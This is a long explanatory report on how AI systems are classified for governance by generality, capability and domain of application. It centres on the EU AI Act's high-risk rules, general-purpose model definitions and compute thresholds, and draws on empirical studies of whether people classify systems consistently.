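# Classifying AI systems by generality, capability and domain of application

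## What do generality, capability and domain mean, and why sort AI systems by them?

Artificial intelligence covers software as different as an email spam filter and an assistant that writes code, drafts contracts and runs experiments. Governments, laboratories and researchers who want to manage the risks of AI therefore sort systems into classes and treat the classes differently. They sort mostly by generality, capability and domain of application. Generality is the range of distinct tasks a model or system can do competently. Capability is how well, or up to what difficulty, it can do a given kind of task. Domain of application is the sector and purpose for which people use it, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses all three.

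### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a working product built on one or more models, with an interface, often some tools, and a setting of use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model of the current kind as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them. The standing instructions that a company writes for its chatbot belong to the system. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, models are essential components of systems but become systems only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added.

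The boundary between model and system can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application. A court convicted its developers of producing obscene material but did not fault the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the behaviour.

It also affects whether one is sorting models or systems. Domain is a property of a system, since a model that nobody has built into anything has no sector or users. Generality is mainly a property of the model, and capability depends on both. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for a 2023 summit, describes how web browsers, calculators and "scaffolds" (programs that make a model plan a task and carry it out step by step) extend what a model can do without retraining. The same model can therefore be more capable in one product than in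 another.

### Generality, capability and domain of application

The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". By this definition, a model that attempts a thousand tasks and fails at all of them is not general, so generality requires a minimum of capability. A narrow system, by contrast, is built for one task or a small set of related tasks; the usual example is playing chess.

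Older writing used "general" for something more ambitious than the legal term "general-purpose" requires. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) report a common distinction in which general AI meant human-level intelligence across a broad range of cognitive tasks. By that definition, they could call most existing systems narrow. Sun and colleagues trace the change through the definitions they collected. Those from 2016 to 2020 mostly describe models made for specific tasks, while the idea of a foundation model, trained on massive data and adaptable to many uses, appeared in 2021. "General-purpose" entered the legal vocabulary soon after.

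Definitions of capability can also include generality. The glossary of the UK government paper, for example, defines capabilities as both the range of tasks a system can perform and its proficiency at them. Keeping generality separate from proficiency is useful because a chess program can beat every human at one task, while a cheap chatbot can do hundreds of tasks passably. Some capability classes have fixed thresholds, while others have thresholds that move. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, and the British definition of a frontier model works the same way. Both thresholds rise whenever a developer releases a more advanced model.

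Domain of application combines a sector with a purpose, because the sector alone is too coarse. Mökander and colleagues give the example of a hospital's time-tracking software, which is hardly a critical system even though healthcare is a critical sector. EU law covers purpose with the term "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

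### Three meanings of "domain"

The word "domain" is confusing because writers on AI use it in at least three senses. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, uses it for sectors of use, listing employment, law enforcement and judicial administration. Mökander and colleagues use "problem domains" of AI research for kinds of mental task, namely perception, reasoning, knowledge, planning and communication. The UK discussion paper uses "domains relevant to loss of control" for fields in which great skill could be dangerous, such as political strategy, weapons design and self-improvement.

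A pharmaceutical company may use a model in biological research, a test may score the model on biology questions, and a safety team may ask whether it could help someone make a pathogen. These are easy to confuse, but a high test score does not establish whether the model is used in research or whether it could help make a pathogen. Three terms distinguish them: *domain of application* is the sector and purpose of use, *ability area* is a kind of mental task used in measurement, and *hazard area* is a field in which a capability could cause severe harm.

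### Four examples

A tool that screens job applications is narrow, and its domain is clear from its description. A speech-transcription model is just as narrow but can be used in any domain where people speak. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines do not class models limited to transcription as general-purpose, even when the amount of computation used to train them would suggest that they are.

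A protein-design model is harder to classify. ESM3, for example, does many distinct tasks within a single science, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that the Commission count this breadth as generality. A frontier general-purpose assistant is broad by any definition.

| Example | Generality | Capability | Domain of application |
|---|---|---|---|
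| Job-application screener | Narrow: scores and ranks applicants | Modest: a recruiter could do the same work, more slowly | Hiring |
| Speech-transcription model | Narrow: turns speech into text | High at its one task | Open: podcasts, clinics, courtrooms |
| Protein-design model | Disputed: many tasks within one science | High in protein biology, little or none elsewhere | Biological research and drug development |
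| Frontier general-purpose assistant | Very broad | At or near the highest of its time in many ability areas | Open: depends on the product and the user |

No single column of the table shows all the differences between the systems. The screener and the transcription model are similar in generality. The assistant and the transcription model both have an open domain, though the transcription model can only transcribe.

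### Why sort at all

A provider that must document an AI system, test it and arrange human oversight has to pay for staff and accept delays, and the authority that checks the documents has only so many inspectors. Mökander and colleagues cite an estimate by the Centre for Data Innovation that the AI Act, then still a proposal, would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. They doubt that the figure is precise but accept that overly broad rules do real damage. Most AI software gives little reason for heavy rules. The *Risk levels* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, lists spam filters, product suggestions and computer games among the vast majority of applications that present no particular risk.

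The Act responds by fitting its rules to "the intensity and scope of the risks", as the European Commission's *Recital 26* page puts it. Organisations also have internal reasons to classify systems. Mökander and colleagues point out that without a shared idea of which systems count, a company will scrutinise projects haphazardly, and its staff will have grounds to think the process unfair. They add that human decision-makers also discriminate and make mistakes, and that new rules for AI should complement, not duplicate, the procedures companies already have for this.

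Regulators who want duties to follow risk have trouble sorting AI systems by risk directly. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but for most uses of AI nobody knows the probability. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, no major framework has yet specified in measurable terms what "acceptable risk" means. Regulators therefore use properties that they can observe, or at least debate systematically, and that bear on how likely or how severe a harm would be.

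### What each property adds

Regulators can tell from a system's domain of application who can be hurt. An error in a job-screening tool can lose someone a job, which is a more serious harm than an evening wasted on a badly recommended film. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a use case in the Act's list of high-risk uses describes the system's purpose and capability, who deploys it, and on whom. Regulators can also tell from the domain which laws already apply. Employers were subject to discrimination law long before they bought screening software, and makers of machinery or medical devices already had to meet product-safety rules.

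Capability sets an upper bound on the harm a system could do or help someone else do. A transcription model may mishear a witness, but it cannot plan a cyberattack, even if its user wants it to. The bound doesn't show how likely the harm is, and any estimate of it is only as reliable as the testing used to make it. The UK discussion paper notes that researchers and users frequently find capabilities in frontier models that pre-release tests missed. Extra tools can also raise the bound, so a model's class may need to be reviewed when someone builds a new product on it.

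The more general an AI system is, the harder it is to list its uses in advance. The provider of a screening tool can state its purpose in a sentence, and an inspector can check the tool against that sentence, but nobody can do this for a frontier assistant. The European Commission says it places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models because people can use these models for many tasks and build them into many different systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses.

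*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that sorting AI systems into fixed classes assumes stable boundaries that the systems do not have. Companies repurpose and recombine them, so a model that looks low-risk alone can produce high-risk results inside a larger chain of decisions, and developers learn to design around the categories. This objection seems right, but of the three properties it applies most strongly to domain, because a new user can change a system's domain overnight without touching the software. Generality partly measures how exposed a system is to that kind of change, which is a reason to record it alongside domain.

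### The switch, the ladder and the matrix

After identifying which properties matter, we still have to decide how to turn them into classes. Mökander and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to classify AI systems for governance and found three patterns. They judged each by whether it covers the right systems, whether non-experts can apply it, and whether it still works as the technology changes.

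The *switch* is a yes-or-no test. For example, under a 2020 standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association, software is an AI system if it acts with some autonomy and adapts to its context. This excludes a program that only arranges information by fixed rules for a human decision-maker. A switch is easy to remember and explain, but autonomy and adaptation come in degrees, so a single cutoff tends to include harmless systems or miss risky ones.

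The *ladder* ranks uses by their potential for harm and adds duties as that potential rises. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five rungs in 2018. The first carries no special measures, the second adds transparency duties or monitoring, the third adds approval before release, the fourth adds continuous oversight by an authority, and the fifth is a complete or partial ban. Because the rungs are defined by harm rather than technique, a ladder remains usable as techniques change. Its weakness is that someone has to assess each use beforehand, under uncertainty, and that person may be a manager who wants to avoid delaying the project.

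A *matrix* classifies systems by several properties at once and assigns precautions based on how they combine. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published one in 2022 with four main dimensions, each subdivided (context; data and input; model; task and output). A matrix describes a system most fully but takes the most work to fill in.

These are ideal types, and they overlap, since a switch is a ladder with two rungs and a ladder is a matrix with one dimension. Lawmakers also combine them, as in the AI Act, which first applies a switch to decide whether something is an AI system and then applies a ladder. Sorting by generality, capability and domain together produces a small matrix, which has the usual problem that a judgement about one property affects the others. Mökander and colleagues reached their conclusions by reasoning from published frameworks. They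 did not test whether two people using the same ladder would put a system on the same rung.

### The scope of the 2023 AI Safety Summit

The British government faced a small version of this problem when it held the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. With two days and room for around 100 participants, it had to decide which AI to discuss. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, sets the scope as frontier AI (highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day) and some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. A diagram in the discussion paper gives AI models for bioengineering as the example of such a narrow system. The scope excludes low-risk narrow systems and foundation models below the frontier.

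The government drew these lines by generality and capability, but it judged capability differently for general and narrow models. A general model qualified by how capable it was compared with other models, while a narrow model qualified by how dangerous its capabilities were. Domain of application played almost no part. The government wanted to focus on misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to domestic policy and to international processes already under way.

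The introduction presents this scope as provisional. The UK government wrote that it kept narrow systems in view because it could not "know for certain how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems" of the future would be, or how far narrow systems might create risk as tools for general ones. The same passage also calls AI in particular use cases "narrow AI systems", which confuses generality with domain. A general-purpose assistant that answers patients' questions has a specific use but is not a narrow system. The discussion paper departed from the summit's scope by leaving out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because they cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks.

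Later work has tended to focus on general-purpose systems. The chapter on risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) examines such systems at the frontier of their capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) goes further by treating loss of control, and serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as risks inherent to advanced general-purpose capabilities that "do not attach to narrow AI systems". This is hard to reconcile with where the 2023 summit's diagram placed bioengineering models. The two could be consistent if breadth within one science counts as generality, so that a protein-design model is not narrow. Otherwise, either the diagram or the 2026 rule is wrong about where biological risk can come from.

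## How are systems classified by domain, and do people agree on the result?

The EU AI Act is the fullest attempt to classify AI systems by domain, and it sorts them mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk uses, which are lawful under strict conditions. The third covers uses that carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and the fourth covers everything else.

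A system's risk level under the EU AI Act depends far more on its purpose than on its software. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* gives the example of emotion recognition. Employers may not use it to read the moods of staff, but the Act permits it at work for medical or safety reasons, in which case it counts as high-risk. The levels can also overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also falls under the transparency rules, so it must disclose that it is a machine. Some legal scholars deny that transparency is a separate level.

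### The two routes through Article 6

Article 6 of the Act determines which AI systems are high-risk. It applies only to software that meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires the software to infer its outputs from its inputs. A program that only carries out rules written by people falls outside the Act, whatever its effects. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways that software meeting the definition can be classified as high-risk.

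The product-safety route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in products that EU law already regulated, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Annex I lists the laws, of which there are about twenty. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it against the law. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as one example.

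Much of the classification depends on the term "safety component", which EU legislators redefined in 2026 because they thought it covered too many systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A recital excludes components that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance. Software that picks the music in a lift is therefore not a safety component, even though the lift is a regulated product. But the legislators kept a second branch of the definition, which covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property. A comfort feature that could set fire to a battery would presumably still qualify, whatever its intended purpose.

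The same regulation moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. For Section B products, Article 6(1) still determines whether the AI is high-risk, but the detailed requirements come from the law covering the product. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The other route, in Article 6(2), is a list of uses. Annex III groups them into eight areas:

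- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system must also match a particular use within its area. Under employment, these uses include recruiting and selecting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance. Even this list does not sort purely by domain, since biometrics, one of its eight areas, is a kind of technology, while the others are sectors or public functions.

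The Commission must review the list every year. If a use is at least as risky as those already listed, the Commission can add it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can only add uses within the eight areas, so a ninth area would need new legislation.

### Why intended purpose carries the classification

On both routes, the class depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider's documents describe it. The practical reason is that a provider must settle the class before it sells the system, when those documents exist but there is no record of use. Purpose also distinguishes products that share the same model, which inspecting the model alone could not do.

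The European Commission asks providers to describe a system's functions and contexts of use unambiguously. Providers assess the system's class themselves, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. They have some influence over the result because the class depends on their description. This arrangement works best for products with a clear purpose and poorly for general-purpose systems.

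Under the Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside a system's intended purpose, so one customer's misuse does not change the class of the product that the provider sells. But under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. So can a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

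### The exceptions and the profiling rule

A system that matches a listed use can still escape the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act, as adopted in 2024, gives four conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
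- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

These exceptions apply only to the Annex III list, so the maker of a safety component cannot use them. The Commission's examples include sorting documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. In each example, the system does not assess the specific case or affect the content of the final decision.

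A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four exceptions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. This rule makes sense because a system that evaluates a person is hard to describe as clerical, even if an official signs the final decision.

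A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, so authorities can at least find the systems for which providers have claimed an exception.

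### The job-application screener, one fact at a time

The screener usually reads applications, then scores and ranks the candidates for a recruiter. It infers the scores, so it is an AI system. Recruitment software is not a product under any of the Annex I laws, so only the list of uses matters. Selecting job applicants is on that list, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example.

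The screener is high-risk even if its ranking is only preparatory and a human recruiter reads the applications carefully afterwards and makes every decision. Its score predicts how well someone would do a job, which is an evaluation of that person's performance at work, so the profiling rule applies.

Changing one fact about the screener can change its class:

| What changes | What decides the outcome | Class |
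|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it scores and ranks applicants | Listed use, with profiling | High-risk |
| It only puts CVs into a common layout | Narrow procedural task, no profiling | Not high-risk |
| It only corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished notes | Improves completed human work, no profiling | Not high-risk |
| It ranks companies' bids for a cleaning contract | Not a listed use | Not high-risk |
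| It rejects applicants by fixed rules that people wrote | Not an AI system | Outside the Act |
| It infers applicants' emotions from video interviews | Emotion recognition in the workplace | Probably banned |
| A customer adapts the layout tool to rank applicants | New intended purpose | High-risk, with the customer as provider |

The layout tool is a fairly safe case, because a recital to the Act gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The bid-ranking tool could run on the same code as the original screener, with only the domain changed. The fixed-rule version is more troubling. It might reject the same people as the original and do them the same harm, yet its technique puts it outside the Act, whatever its domain.

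A tool that flags applications without a required driving licence is harder to classify. Its provider could say that it checks whether a form is complete, which is procedural, while an authority could say that it filters applicants, which is close to the wording of the listed use. Careful lawyers could also disagree about whether the tool profiles anyone, since that depends on whether checking a single fact about a person "evaluates" them.

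### The draft guidelines and the postponed dates

The Commission's guidelines are meant to settle such cases. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, according to the blog post *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026). The Commission missed that deadline and published only a draft, on 19 May 2026. Of the draft's 451 numbered paragraphs, 433 are in the chapters on the two routes, which suggests that Article 6 needs a lot of interpretation. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

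Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not adopted one by early December 2026. The guide predicts that authorities will start from the Commission's reading anyway, so a provider that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

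The Digital Omnibus also gave providers more time by moving the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists 29 May 2026 as the Omnibus's adoption date, which seems to be a mistake. The Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June, the signing on 8 July and publication on 24 July.

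The delay came partly because the technical standards that tell providers in detail how to comply were not ready. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

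If a provider puts a screener on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same type and model share this exemption, as the European Union explains in a recital. Two identical screeners could therefore be subject to different rules because one reached the market a month earlier. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

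### A list of uses or an assessment of each system?

The main objection to this method is that it classifies a system without anyone assessing that system. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes the list as an abstract risk assessment, in which the legislators judged kinds of use in advance. A carefully tested screener that a small charity uses twice a year belongs to the same class as a poorly tested one that rejects thousands of people a week. The paper adds that the EU institutions have never presented a specific method for calculating risk, either in the original proposal's impact assessment or in later guidelines.

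The exceptions in Article 6(3) allow some assessment of the individual system, but only to take harmless systems out of the class. A dangerous system whose use is not on the list stays outside the class until the Commission adds that use. The provider carries out the assessment and benefits if the system is placed in a lower class. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns of "risk hacking", in which providers choose methods or adjust measurable features until a system appears safe enough to avoid the rules.

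Defenders of a list can argue that it gives legal certainty. A company can check the list before it spends money on development, and an authority can enforce it without first having to prove probabilities. The danger of risk hacking also supports using a list, because a full assessment of every system would give providers many more judgements to manipulate. A list also treats competitors alike. On balance, the case for a list seems stronger as long as there is no agreed way to measure the risk of a single system.

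But this kind of certainty requires that different people using the same list usually put a given system in the same class, which researchers can test.

### The OECD framework

The OECD took a different approach and developed a framework for describing individual systems. Mökander and colleagues counted four main dimensions in it, but the version published in 2022 has five, because it divides context into two:

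- *People and planet* covers who uses the system, whom it affects, whether those people can opt out, and what it does to their rights and well-being.
- *Economic context* covers the sector, the business function, how critical the activity is and how widely the system is deployed.
- *Data and input* covers where the data come from, who or what collects them, and their structure.
- *AI model* covers the type of model and how its developers built it.
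- *Task and output* covers what the system does, such as recognition or forecasting, and how autonomously it acts.

Domain of application falls mostly under economic context, and the framework records effects on people separately. For the screener, a user of the framework would note that it is used in recruitment, that applicants usually cannot opt out, that it learned from past hiring data, and that it ranks applicants for a human to choose from. This describes the screener in much more detail than its place in Annex III does. However, the framework does not turn the description into a class with legal duties, so a regulator would still have to decide which combinations of features matter.

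### The CSET experiment

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested four frameworks on members of the public, including an early version of the OECD framework. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports the results. In two rounds in late 2020, 361 people in the United States, recruited online, read short descriptions of real systems and made 1,831 classifications. The systems included a missile defence system, a credit-scoring tool and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go.

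Three of the frameworks (A, B and C) had only two dimensions, autonomy and impact, and differed mainly in how they labelled the levels of autonomy. Framework D, an early version of the OECD framework, had nine dimensions, including sector, type of user and structure of the data. Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of participants chose the same level for a given system and dimension, and accurate if at least 65% chose the level that experts had assigned.

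Even with the best frameworks, people agreed only about half the time. Participants using Framework D were consistent on 51% of the 63 combinations of system and dimension, and those using Framework C on 44%. Across all the frameworks, the average participant matched the experts on 51% of the dimensions they classified.

In the results for separate dimensions, a large majority of participants identified the sector correctly for four of the seven systems in Framework D. The credit-scoring tool was easy to place because lending clearly belongs to finance. There was no such majority for a tool that rates the quality of face images, one that finds icebergs in satellite pictures, or one that helps rescue crews spot people at sea. Aiken attributes these failures to descriptions that left the setting unclear. For example, participants assigned the face-image tool to sectors ranging from communications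 to public administration because its description never named a specific use.

Participants had more trouble with technical properties. Those using Framework C agreed on the level of impact for five of eight systems but on autonomy for only two. For three systems, participants using Framework D gave answers on the structure of the data that were no better than random. These results modestly support sorting by domain, since outsiders can recognise a system's setting more easily than its inner workings. They also show why intended purpose needs a precise description, since people cannot place a system in a sector without knowing what it is for.

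Better wording led participants to agree more often under Framework C than under Framework A. Framework C replaced "high", "medium" and "low" autonomy with "action", "decision" and "perception", according to how much the system does before a human has to step in. A one-page summary of the levels also improved the results. Participants' self-rated familiarity with AI made no significant difference. Eleven US government staff matched the experts on 58% of dimensions, compared with 52% for the public, but eleven people are too few to tell us much.

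Aiken suggests that news coverage of facial recognition may also have influenced participants' answers about the face-image tool. Nearly two-thirds (64%) thought the tool threatened fundamental rights, although developers used it only to check picture quality. Participants were also reluctant to call any AI system's activity non-critical, apart from playing Go.

These figures need some caution. The experts disagreed among themselves, so Aiken considers accuracy a weaker measure than consistency. The participants also had only a few sentences about each system, while a provider under the AI Act has all the documents. However, unlike a provider, the participants had nothing to gain from a low classification.

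### Practitioners applying the Act

People who know their own systems also have difficulty classifying them. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied 78 employees of a large industrial company who used a web tool to classify AI systems under the final text of the Act. The tool asked, in a fixed order, whether the Act applied to the system, whether the Act banned it, whether either route through Article 6 covered it and whether an exception applied. Two legal experts had checked the tool's logic. The researchers watched 11 of the employees classify systems from their own work, and the other 67 used the tool alone.

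Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 said they had trouble deciding whether one of the Annex I product laws covered their system and required a third-party assessment. Answering this takes detailed knowledge of each law, which Schnitzer and colleagues think most practitioners can't be expected to have.

In the observed sessions, people also struggled with the definitions of "AI system" and "safety component". The AI Act and the machinery rules define "safety component" differently, so an engineer who knows one definition can misapply the other without noticing. The 2026 amendments made the Act's definition clearer but probably did not remove this problem, since Article 6(1) still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk. Several participants also answered the tool's questions about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse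 their system, when the questions were about its intended use, and some misclassified their systems as a result.

The 31% figure for people who reported difficulty probably understates the problem, because someone who confidently misreads a term would not report difficulty. The study did not measure how many of the 67 chose the correct class, or whether two people would classify the same system the same way. An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues, which Schnitzer and colleagues cite, did test the accuracy of people without legal training, but it used a draft of the Act.

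Most of the complaints were about product law, and few were about the list of uses in Annex III. Annex III may provide the certainty its defenders expect, but the pattern could equally reflect the sample. The 11 systems in the observed sessions came from settings such as factory automation, power grids, procurement and trains, and none screened job applicants or scored borrowers. People at a bank or a recruitment agency might find the product laws irrelevant and the list of uses difficult.

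Participants working alone opened definitions and examples more than any other kind of help. Only about 9% clicked on an expert's contact details, although participants rated having an expert available as the most helpful support in the questionnaire. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified systems that gives the reasoning for each step. The Commission's draft guidelines now supply many such examples, but nobody seems to have tested whether people who read them agree more often.

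## How is generality defined and measured?

Besides listing high-risk uses, the EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. These duties apply only if a model is general enough, so the Commission needs to define and measure generality.

### Three definitions

The simplest way to define generality is by the number of tasks a system can do. By this measure, a model that can translate, summarise and write code is more general than one that can only translate. But it is hard to decide what counts as one task, since programming could be one task or several hundred. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, note that the definition of a task also affects what a "wide range" of tasks means, because a few broad tasks can span as wide a range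 as many specific ones.

Another definition bases generality on whether a model can handle tasks that its developer did not train it for. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the most ambitious version, a mathematical agent called AIXI that Marcus Hutter proposed. In principle, AIXI can learn to act well in any environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run it, so it serves only as an ideal. Regulators care about generality because nobody can list a general model's uses in advance, and this definition comes closest to that concern. This ability is hard to test because developers train models on so much text that an examiner can rarely be sure a task is new.

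Generality can also mean an even spread of capability across tasks. By this definition, a model that writes very well but cannot do arithmetic is less general than one that does both fairly well. But if evenness were the only criterion, a model that improved only at writing could become less general, and a model that failed at everything would count as perfectly general, so the definition also needs a minimum level of capability.

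A model can be general under one definition but not another. Suppose a company trains a model on 500 separate office tasks, and the model does all of them well but can do nothing else. It is general if we count tasks or measure how even its capability is across those 500, but not if we test whether it can take on new ones.

### Two classes or five levels

Many writers divide AI systems into just two classes, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Morris and colleagues, who proposed the Google DeepMind levels of capability, as an example. For Morris and colleagues, a narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees and that we need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. They propose five levels, plus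 a zero for systems that cannot do any task:

| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transferring the skill even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several areas that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
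| G.4 | Work successfully in most areas of human mental work | None |
| G.5 | Do every mental task that humans can do | None |

A two-way split would probably put AlphaGo and the Waymo car in the same class, even though the car must plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules. On the five-level scale, the job-application screener and the transcription model would both be G.1. A protein-design model would probably be G.2, and a frontier assistant G.3 or, by late 2026, arguably G.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the level should help determine the scope of the rules. A highly specialised system can cause serious harm within one field, while a general one can cause harm across several.

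Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale has no test. They place each system by describing what it does, and they do not explain how to count areas to tell "several" from "most". The standard of performance also seems to drop as the levels rise, from mastery at G.1 and G.2 to successful operation at G.3. A mediocre chatbot can therefore reach G.3, but it is unclear where a mediocre self-driving car belongs.

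### What Article 3(63) leaves open

The EU AI Act divides AI models into two classes, general-purpose models and all others. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to integrate it into a variety of systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

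The legislators did not specify how many tasks make a wide range, how different two tasks must be to count as distinct, or how well a model must perform each task. They also left unclear whether "significant generality" is a separate requirement or just another way of saying that a model can perform a wide range of tasks.

Three recitals (explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act) give some guidance. Recital 97 bases the definition on what the model can do. Recital 98 says a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, without labels written by people. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example.

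The only number is in Recital 98, and it measures a model's size rather than what it can do. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, notes in its draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) that the recital also doesn't specify what counts as "a large amount of data".

In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission clarified that a model working only with text, or only with images, can still be general if that medium is flexible enough. A model can also still be general if its developer has tuned it to be especially good at one task or in one field.

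### The 10^23 FLOP rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a quick test. A model should count as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or it can generate images or video from text.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so 10^23 FLOP is a hundred thousand billion billion operations. A separate threshold of 10^25 FLOP concerns systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

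The Commission considered it unfeasible to list the tasks that a general model must do, because such models have too many uses. It also wanted a test that was simple to check, since many companies have to work out whether the duties apply to them. Training compute suits this purpose because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. For many large language models, a provider can estimate it with a short formula:

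C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text. The formula multiplies by six because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. One of the Commission's example models has 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

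A provider can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. An example image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half their peak, this comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

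The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from Recital 98. The Commission looked at eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters and found training compute between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The recital's size and compute conditions can give opposite results for the same model. The largest of the eight, with 3.8 billion parameters, meets the size condition but falls below the compute threshold because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, fails the size condition, but its 36 trillion training tokens put it above the compute threshold.

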